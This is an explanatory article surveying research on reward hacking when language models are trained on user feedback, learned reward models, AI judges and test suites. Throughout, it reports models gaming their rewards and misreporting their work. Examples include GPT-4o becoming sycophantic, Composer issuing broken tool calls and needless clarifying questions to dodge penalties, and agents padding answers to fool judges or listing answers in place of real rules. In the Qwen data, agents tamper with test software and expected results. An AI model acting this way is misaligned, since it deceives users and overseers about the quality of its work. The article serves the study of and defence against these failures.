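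OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed other things, including memory and the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

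This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data, so the episode doesn't prove that the buttons caused the problem. It is better evidence of how the problem went undetected. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. User approval was part of both the reward and the check on the result, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on both. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

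Thumbs data can also mislead because people press the buttons only at certain moments. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chat model in production, describes models that predicted whether a user would press thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, their scores agreed well with those of an ordinary reward model, but the developers found them unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and rewarded the final answer instead, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so it gave higher scores to flattery. And because the balance of positive and negative feedback varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, it could predict the feedback from the kind of conversation without regard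 to the answer's quality. The developers kept these scores only to help rank answers when choosing which ones the model should imitate.

### Training on users at work

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains more directly on its users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of its Composer model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases the new version. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delays fell by 10.3%.

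Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative verdicts. The first involved tool calls, which Composer issues to read files or run commands. The training pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, and the model succeeds on a hard task 30% of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

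Composer's other trick was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward would ever have made editing the better choice again. The share of responses with edits would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed the decline and changed the reward. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the predicted thumbs-up had the opposite effect and discouraged questions. Both effects depended on how the system scored a turn before the user had really reacted to it.

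Such turns are common. About three quarters of the engineers' replies in the Qwen Team's data were neutral. If each of the 125,528 conversations opened with one request, the data contain about 410,000 replies, of which roughly 82,000 were negative and 14,000 positive. A policy rewarded in proportion to such replies could gain more by avoiding complaints than by earning praise. The AI judge that labelled the replies was confident about 81.8% of the negative ones but only 18.7% of the neutral ones. More than half the complaints concerned faulty execution, and about a fifth concerned misunderstood requests.

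The Qwen Team trained directly on the recorded conversations rather than using these labels to build a reward model, which it expected a stronger policy to exploit. It tried three methods. Plain imitation teaches the model to reproduce everything the assistant wrote, including work that users rejected. Reweighted imitation gives praised work more weight and criticised work less. Span-KTO makes the model more likely than its starting version to produce the praised stretches and less likely to produce the criticised ones, while imitating the neutral ones as usual.

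| Benchmark | Plain imitation | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench (Alibaba's internal software tasks) | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench (following the instructions of a coding tool) | 62.3% | 67.4% |

Span-KTO also gained 7.8 points on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Reweighting helped less, adding one point on SWE-bench Verified, and it was easy to get wrong. Removing the criticised stretches entirely lowered the average score across three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, evidently because the work users rejected still contained plenty worth imitating. Reducing the weight of those stretches by a fifth instead raised the average to 44.4%.

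These gains show that user feedback contains useful information, since most of the benchmarks are scored by running code. They provide little evidence about how easily a model could exploit that feedback, because the model trained on a fixed set of old conversations and could not learn which new outputs would please the engineers.

### Whether users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a policy more to exploit, since any step from collecting data to computing the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulated task, where it just earns a higher score. Real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so each trick shows up as a problem that engineers can fix.

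*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives this some support. In that study, a model revised flawed answers with or without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback repaired more of the flaws, yet an AI judge tended to prefer a large model's revisions made without it. Cursor's two cases fit the argument less well. The policy exploited the rules that turned users' behaviour into reward, and Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring how often the model edited code. Jackson and colleagues also make their claim conditional on the reward accurately capturing what users want, which is the point in doubt.

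Users are probably hardest to fool when a failure soon affects them, such as a program crash. They offer much less protection when the wrong answer is pleasant, as with GPT-4o, or when the harm takes time to appear. A user who asked for a faster sales report might keep the stale-copy patch, which would then count as an edit that stayed in the codebase. With a new version every five hours, four could go out before the saved page expired.

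People also supervise agents less carefully as the agents do more, according to evidence that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Users who must approve one step after another stop reading what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Experienced developers trust an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper extends Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

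Mitchell and colleagues argue that if training counts these approvals as successes, it can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next approval even less careful. Theirs is a position paper, and nobody has yet shown the full loop in a controlled experiment. But it identifies a problem that Cursor's argument leaves out, which is that human overseers, unlike benchmarks, get tired. It also suggests a check in which developers plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the overseers catch.

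Cursor expects user feedback to become rarer as agents work for hours in the background, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That seems plausible for software whose faults are easy to see. But if a large result has a subtle fault, the user would have only one chance to notice it, after seeing little of how the agent produced it.

### What AI assistance adds

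One response is to give raters better tools. Jain and colleagues, who sent an AI rater's least confident cases to people, also tested nine kinds of AI assistance for those people. Groups saw different parts of the AI's output: search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, a verdict or a confidence score.

On the 280 hardest sentences, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters search results with quoted evidence but no verdict raised accuracy to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement from any kind of help. These raters did better than unaided raters when the AI's own verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing two AI arguments for opposite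 conclusions did not help.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with a majority vote of evidence-assisted raters gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set of sentences, two points more than combining them with earlier unaided ratings. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the same pool of people gave the assisted ratings later. In a final round, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1% at the start, and combining their ratings with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3%.

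By the final round, the quoted evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and raters who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those who worked alone, so the tools need frequent retesting. The study doesn't show how well they would work under training pressure, because the sentences came from ordinary Gemini answers rather than from a policy trained to get past these raters.

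## Learned reward models and AI judges under training pressure

Learned judges are cheap to run and can score answers without fatigue. But a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers that an earlier policy wrote, and those comparisons give little information about answers of a different kind. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, so it eventually writes answers unlike any that people compared.

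Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues showed in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the same comparisons can produce reward models that behave differently. For each of three tasks, such as summarising Reddit posts, they trained 25 reward models of the same size on the same data and varied only the random seeds. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the same kind. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of sixteen new summaries or chat answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. The disagreement grew as a policy trained against one of them. A test on ordinary answers therefore can't show how a reward model will behave when a policy trains against it.

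### How true quality rises and then falls

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how optimizing against a learned reward model affects answer quality. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work as a "gold" model and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. The team then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a proxy's scores and used the gold model to score the policy's answers separately.

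The true score rose at first and later fell. One formula fitted the curves well:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here R is the true reward, measured from the starting policy's average, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. (The formula fails very close to the start, where its slope becomes infinite.)

If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the slope of the curve, α − β − β · log d, equals 0.5 − 0.5 · log d. It reaches zero when log d is 1, so the true reward peaks at about 1.36 when d is about 2.7. When d is about 7.4, log d is 2 and the bracket is zero, so the policy is no better than when it started. The proxy's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, and the last column below assumes that it rises one for one with d.

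| d | KL divergence | True reward | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 | 5.0 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.00 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 | 10.0 |

A developer who watches only the proxy's score has no reason to stop at 2.7.

With larger proxies, the decline started later. As the proxy grew, α stayed about the same and β shrank smoothly. If β in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves to about d = 4.5 and rises to 1.79. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

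Surprisingly, a larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and true scores. The team compared only two sizes and warned that the pattern might not hold for a model able to manipulate its judge deliberately. A KL penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not improve the true reward at any given divergence, though the team thought this result might depend on the settings used.

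Random error in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. If the proxy's score is the true score plus an independent error that varies just as much, training selects equally for quality and for error, and the true reward rises half as fast as the proxy's. But under the paper's assumptions, this kind of error never makes the true reward fall. The true reward falls only if the relation between the proxy and the true score changes as the answers change. For example, the proxy may learn to reward length because longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, and the policy then keeps adding words after they have stopped helping.

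The law does not account for raters' mistakes, because it treats the gold judge's scores as the truth. If raters prefer the stale-copy patch, a gold judge trained on their verdicts will score it higher too, and a policy that writes more stale copies will appear to improve on the curve. The peak could come earlier if the policy were measured against what people actually wanted.

### What more comparisons buy

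The 2022 experiments found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one by treating training as a choice among answers whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of n random answers is on average about σ√(2 log n) better than a typical one. A policy allowed a divergence of K from its starting point can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers, a gain of about σ√(2K).

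The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about any others. If a fraction p of those answers is relevant to a given prompt, then

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With 100,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the logarithm is 7.6. The gain can't exceed about 3.9σ, and divergence beyond 7.6 adds no further gain. With ten times as many comparisons, the logarithm rises to 9.9 and the limit to about 4.5σ, a 14% increase. The divergence that a developer allows should therefore grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

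To test this, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The results for that proxy are therefore much stronger evidence against fast growth than for √(log M) over log M. The fits for the larger proxies favoured √(log M) more clearly. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels.

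The new law adds an estimate of how far a given amount of data can take a policy, but it doesn't describe how quickly quality falls beyond that point. The tests involved no policy training or human raters. Instead, the team picked the best of up to 8,192 existing answers or reweighted those answers by their scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning uses up far more divergence than such selection does, so a limit like 7.6 can't be copied directly into a training recipe.

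### Several reward models at once

Reward models that disagree on unusual answers give a developer some warning, and an ensemble makes use of it by combining their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to do so. One takes the average of the scores, another takes the lowest, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

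R = average score − λ · variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models score an odd answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score a sound answer 1.5. Averaging favours the odd answer, 2 to 1.5. Taking the lowest score favours the sound answer, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting λ times the variance from the average also favours the sound answer. With λ at 0.5, the odd answer gets 0 because its scores have a variance of 4, and the sound answer stays at 1.5.

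The experiments copied the 2022 design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold judge and, in the main runs, five proxies of 44 million parameters. The team also ran them with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters. When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to any over-optimisation. With clean labels, the chosen answers scored up to about 30% higher than those picked by a single reward model, and with noisy labels up to about 75% higher. Simple averaging still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy.

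In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final quality. Building the ensemble took only modest extra compute because its members were separately fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, but every answer then needs five scores instead of one.

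Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their tasks and got a more mixed result. Ensembles beat single reward models, and members from separate pretraining runs worked better than members that differed only in fine-tuning. That diversity takes a lot of compute, because it requires pretraining five models from scratch. Some errors still survived because all the members shared them. For example, every reward model in one ensemble gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Policies trained against ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was summary quality. Chat assistants trained this way overused formulaic layouts.

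Averaging reward models cancels only the errors they don't share, which is why *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats when averaging helps as a separate question. If the errors of k reward models have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times that of a single model. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6 times that of a single model, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5 times. On the sales report page, five reward models trained on the same raters' judgments would probably all favour the stale copy.

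### Length and strange strings

AI judges that follow written instructions don't need comparisons from raters, but they have their own biases, and a common one is favoring longer answers. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call exploiting style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. They suggest this happens because a single score can capture length much more easily than a quality such as conciseness.

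In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy learned to write the next line of a conversation, with a 3-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The policy exploited the judge by writing long monologues, repeatedly reaffirming details, asking needless questions, repeating recent lines word for word and putting several alternative replies in brackets. Better filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model, but its price and usage limits ruled it out as the training judge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the general problem that correcting one bias shifts training pressure to others.

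A more careful length control may avoid some of this. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies each answer's reward by a factor that depends on its length relative to the other answers in its group. This shortened the answers while preserving or improving ability, both with reward models and with programmatic verifiers. Because programmatic verifiers do not favour length, the result suggests that outputs can grow longer than necessary even without a biased judge. When the judge is biased, a length control corrects only the excess length and leaves the judge's other errors in place.

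Another approach is to change what the judge receives. *The Verification Horizon* reports that when the Qwen Team trained policies to write web pages, judges that worked from code and screenshots led the policies to write more and more styling and scripting code, which raised their scores. Training with an interactive judge, which operates the page in a browser and scores the recording, produced higher test scores, and output length stayed stable. The team attributes this to basing the reward on what the page does. However, the interactive judge also receives the source code, so length exploitation remains possible.

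The interactive judge takes more resources than a single reading of the code, because each page needs a plan of actions, a browser session and a judge that can process images. The team decided against an agent that would choose each click after seeing the previous result, because it would have used too many resources and its mistakes would have compounded. As a further test, the team had an unfinished Qwen model write four pages per task, used the judge to select among them, and trained the model to imitate the selection. The model's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Because the actions are fixed in advance, the judge can still miss faults that appear only after an unplanned step.

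Judges can also fail on text that no ordinary user would write. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated phone with email, messages and a calendar, in which an agent carries out tasks. A program checks exact details, such as whether the agent replied to the right email, and a language model judge compares free text with a reference answer. On search tasks, they check only the agent's final message to the user. During reinforcement learning, the agent began filling that message with increasingly complicated fragments of code. In one case, the user had asked which contact shared the most calendar events with them. The agent's message was mostly nested instructions for counting events and never named anyone, but the judge accepted it.

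Adding a general check on the style of the message stopped this, but it required asking the judge one more question. How the work is divided between program and model also seems to matter. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the combined verifier matched the human labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. When a language model alone judged the whole attempt, with all the criteria in its prompt, it matched the labels 72% of the time, and 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct.

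### Rubrics with weak and strong judges

Grading with a rubric should reward length and polish less than giving a single overall score does. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested how well this holds up in training. The team, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The weak training judge was GPT-4o mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs substantially more to run. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

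The paper's exploitation rate measures how much of what the policy has just learned is spurious. Every 25 training steps, the team listed the criteria that the training judge had started crediting since the last check. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
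|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, wrongly credited criteria made up about 10% of all medical decisions before training, but 39% of the new credits at the first check. The judge's overall error rate therefore greatly understated how often training rewarded a mistake. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Performance on the separate HealthBench test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas under the strong judge it was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation under the weak medical judge, which fits the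 2022 finding that policy size makes little difference.

The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. For example, a criterion might require a drug's dose and side effects, but the answer gives only the dose. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea in place of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of causes was almost the same.

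The paper also gives a way to tell when to stop training without consulting stronger judges. The policy writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in its prompt, and the method compares each answer's probability under the policy with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas going by the training judge's score would have meant stopping at or near the end of the run. The rubric's wording supplies information that a weak judge's verdicts lack, but it can't reveal a problem that the rubric never mentions.

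Such problems were large in the medical run with the strong judge, where the panel compared answers from before and after training. The panel's judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The weak judge led to roughly twice the drop in overall quality in medicine, so a better judge reduced the damage, but it could not penalise faults missing from the rubric.

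About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. It is much easier to list what a good answer includes than every way it could mislead. Training raised the share of "contain this" criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and included more false claims. The team didn't train with rebalanced rubrics, so it hasn't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. It also ran each configuration only once. The panel could also share blind spots with the training judges, although it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

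### Convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues found that training against a stand-in for human judgement could make wrong answers more convincing to people. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a similar test on AI judges that have no reference answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school maths questions, judged its own answers and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. The answer format left the model little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low. A program that played no part in training checked the final answers against the correct ones.

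The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. As a control, Zhou trained the same model with the program's verdicts as the reward. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so the judge's errors caused the inflation, not the training method.

Other judges accepted the new wrong answers too, although none of them had taken part in training.

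| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (Qwen, 4 billion parameters) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring the three judges to agree helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. They jointly accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected from their separate rates. Zhou's explanation is that each judge rates how plausible an answer looks, so a more plausible-looking answer scores higher with all of them. Training against the three judges' unanimous verdict raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, which played no part in the training, accepted 85% of them, up from 56%.

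The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own solution before comparing it with the candidate's. It accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, but 1.2% when it had to write its solution first. A judge that solved the problem without the candidate's answer in its prompt did equally well, and still accepted 97% of correct answers. When this second method provided the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

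Zhou argues that a judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it fails to solve the problem. The Qwen judge solved 93% of these questions when it had room to reason, which capped its rate of accepting wrong answers at 7%. By the same logic, the fix fails when the judge can't do the task. In a test on programming problems, where the judge picked the best of sixteen programs, committing to its own solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's over-rating from 38 to 23 percentage points. It increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's over-rating from 59 to 64 points, because most of the smaller judge's own programs were wrong.

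This limit is serious because developers most need a trustworthy judge for tasks at the edge of what their models can do, where a judge's own solutions are least reliable. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, and generating the extra solution adds compute to every verdict. Training with it did not improve the policy's accuracy.

The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is usually right has little opportunity to exploit the judge's errors. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time, and the gap after training was about 9 percentage points instead of 74. The main experiment is therefore an extreme case, but a model facing problems beyond its ability is in a similar position. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model, the judge's approval didn't rise at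 all in two of the runs, so exploitation was not inevitable even in this extreme case.

### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

Since some flawed judges do little harm, developers need a way to recognise the dangerous ones before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. In the task, software gates decide whether to allow an AI agent's request, based on ten features such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of these features, so a program can work out which ones determined any decision. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to explain the decisions by citing features. Its true reward drops if it leaves out features that mattered or cites ones that didn't.

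The team then trained the model on deliberately flawed versions of this score. The sufficiency check tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. If three features matter and an explanation cites those three and five others, the sufficiency check gives it full marks, but its true score is only 0.55. A recall check, which tests only whether the explanation includes the features that mattered, would also give it full marks. An outcome check rewards the right decision, "allow" or "block", whatever the reasons.

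Before training, the team tested each flawed check on prepared explanations of known quality and measured its selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The true score was 0.731 before reinforcement learning.

| Training reward | Selection error | Reward at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | Same as the true score | 0.871 |
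| Sufficiency check | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall check | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Outcome check | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Under the sufficiency check, the model learned to cite seven or eight of the ten features, and its explanations became less accurate while its reward approached the maximum. Under the outcome check, nearly every answer already contained the right decision, so all the answers in a group got the same reward and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps.

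The size of a check's error alone was a poor guide to whether it would harm training. Random mistakes in reading which features an explanation cited produced a selection error of 0.143, slightly more than the recall check's, but they only weakened the signal. The sufficiency and recall checks scored explanations above their true value for a habit that the model could easily adopt. Flawed checks that still mostly ranked explanations correctly did no harm. One of these used an AI judge, and training with it went about as well as training with the exact score. That judge only had to identify the features an explanation cited, while a program decided whether they were the right ones. Zhou's judges had to decide themselves whether an answer was correct.

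The team repeated the comparison with other models, software and settings. The policy trained on the sufficiency check did worse than the one trained on the exact score in all ten repeat runs, and clearly worse in seven. The size of the gap varied unpredictably, so the test before training helps to identify a dangerous judge but not to predict how much damage it will do.

The test requires no training, but someone must supply examples of known quality, and it exposes only the tricks that person has thought of. For the sales report page, an engineer could write the query patch, the stale-copy patch and a few padded or broken versions, then check whether the judge ever scores a worse patch above a better one.

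## Tests and answer checkers under training pressure

Length, a firm tone and a plausible argument all raised the scores of learned judges. None of them changes the result of a test suite, which runs the code without using the accompanying summary. Programmatic verifiers are appealing largely because people hope that persuasive writing can't influence a program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and cites an earlier survey that presents RLVR as almost free of reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

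Simple answer matching holds up fairly well under training pressure. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained policies on maths problems with different checkers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the answers to 1,000 training questions, as a stand-in for the truth. Rewards from a language model fine-tuned to check answers diverged from GPT-4o's judgments, while rewards from a rule-based checker did not.

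Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the maths answers that these checkers accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of the right answers. Rejecting a right answer loses training signal, but it gives a policy nothing to exploit. Test suites for code more often err by accepting wrong solutions, and an agent that can run commands has more ways to pass them.

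### Three weaknesses

Tests can check too little. The stale-copy patch passes both tests on the sales report page because neither adds an order between visits.

The environment can also leak the answer. Most training tasks for coding agents come from real projects, where a developer has already fixed the problem. If a copy of that fix survives in the project's history or on the internet, the agent can find it and submit it. The patch may be correct, but training has rewarded looking for a finished fix, which won't exist when someone brings a new problem.

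Finally, the agent may be able to alter the checker. If it can edit the timing test, or the software that runs the test, it can earn full reward even though the page still takes eight seconds to open.

Each weakness needs its own fix, as *Multi-step SWE* (2026) illustrates. In this benchmark, coding agents keep building on their own code. To prevent tampering, the verifier rebuilds the program from the agent's source files, stops the agent's processes before computing the reward, and gives zero if fewer tests run than expected. To prevent memorised answers, it creates some inputs only at grading time and changes the values in published tests so that the expected results are new. The designers also attacked their own verifiers with submissions meant to earn reward without doing the work. These safeguards don't help if the tests don't match the task.

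Agents that can tamper with their checker do not always learn to cheat. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which eight models could overwrite the test software. Only two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. In another part of the experiment, six models first trained on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

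### Lists in place of rules

Even a checker that the agent can't tamper with and that applies its criterion perfectly can check too little. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows this with puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the answer to the same trains and compares the results with the labels. An answer that only lists the eastbound trains by name therefore passes, although it doesn't explain the labels.

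To catch such answers, the team renamed every train and car and checked each answer again. A rule about red cars still passes after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. The team counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check but failed the renamed one. The table covers the two hardest of the four difficulty levels, with 250 puzzles in each.

| Model | Medium: solved with a real rule | Medium: shortcuts | Hard: solved with a real rule | Hard: shortcuts |
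|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 3 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 74% | 23 | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 50% | 14 | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 26% | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 147 | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 11% | 3 | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 11% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 0 | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 74% of the hard puzzles. Some models disguised the list as a rule that mentioned particular cars by name. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more real rules but also took more shortcuts.

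Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because no model trained without it took any. That comparison is suggestive at best. They had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, GPT-5 took only four shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, and two OLMo models known to have trained with RLVR took none. The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models is more interesting, since the newer one had the same kind of training for longer and took 13 shortcuts across all four levels.

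Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps and changed only the checker. With the ordinary checker, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the training reward kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles stalled, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle, but it isolates the cause and shows that the fix didn't require a more capable judge.

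### Shortcuts in the Qwen Team's coding agents

Before training its coding agents, the Qwen Team closed the obvious leaks by removing later changes from each project's history and cutting off the network wherever the task didn't need it. An automated review then checked the agents' actions for suspect behaviour. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
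|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Aiming the patch at the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

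Only attempts in which the agent looked for an existing solution passed more often than average. The Qwen Team interprets this as a sign that its hardening had removed much of the benefit of the other behaviours. Another possible explanation is that agents tamper mainly when they are stuck, so their pass rate would be low even if tampering helped. The correlations are all weak, between −0.11 and +0.05.

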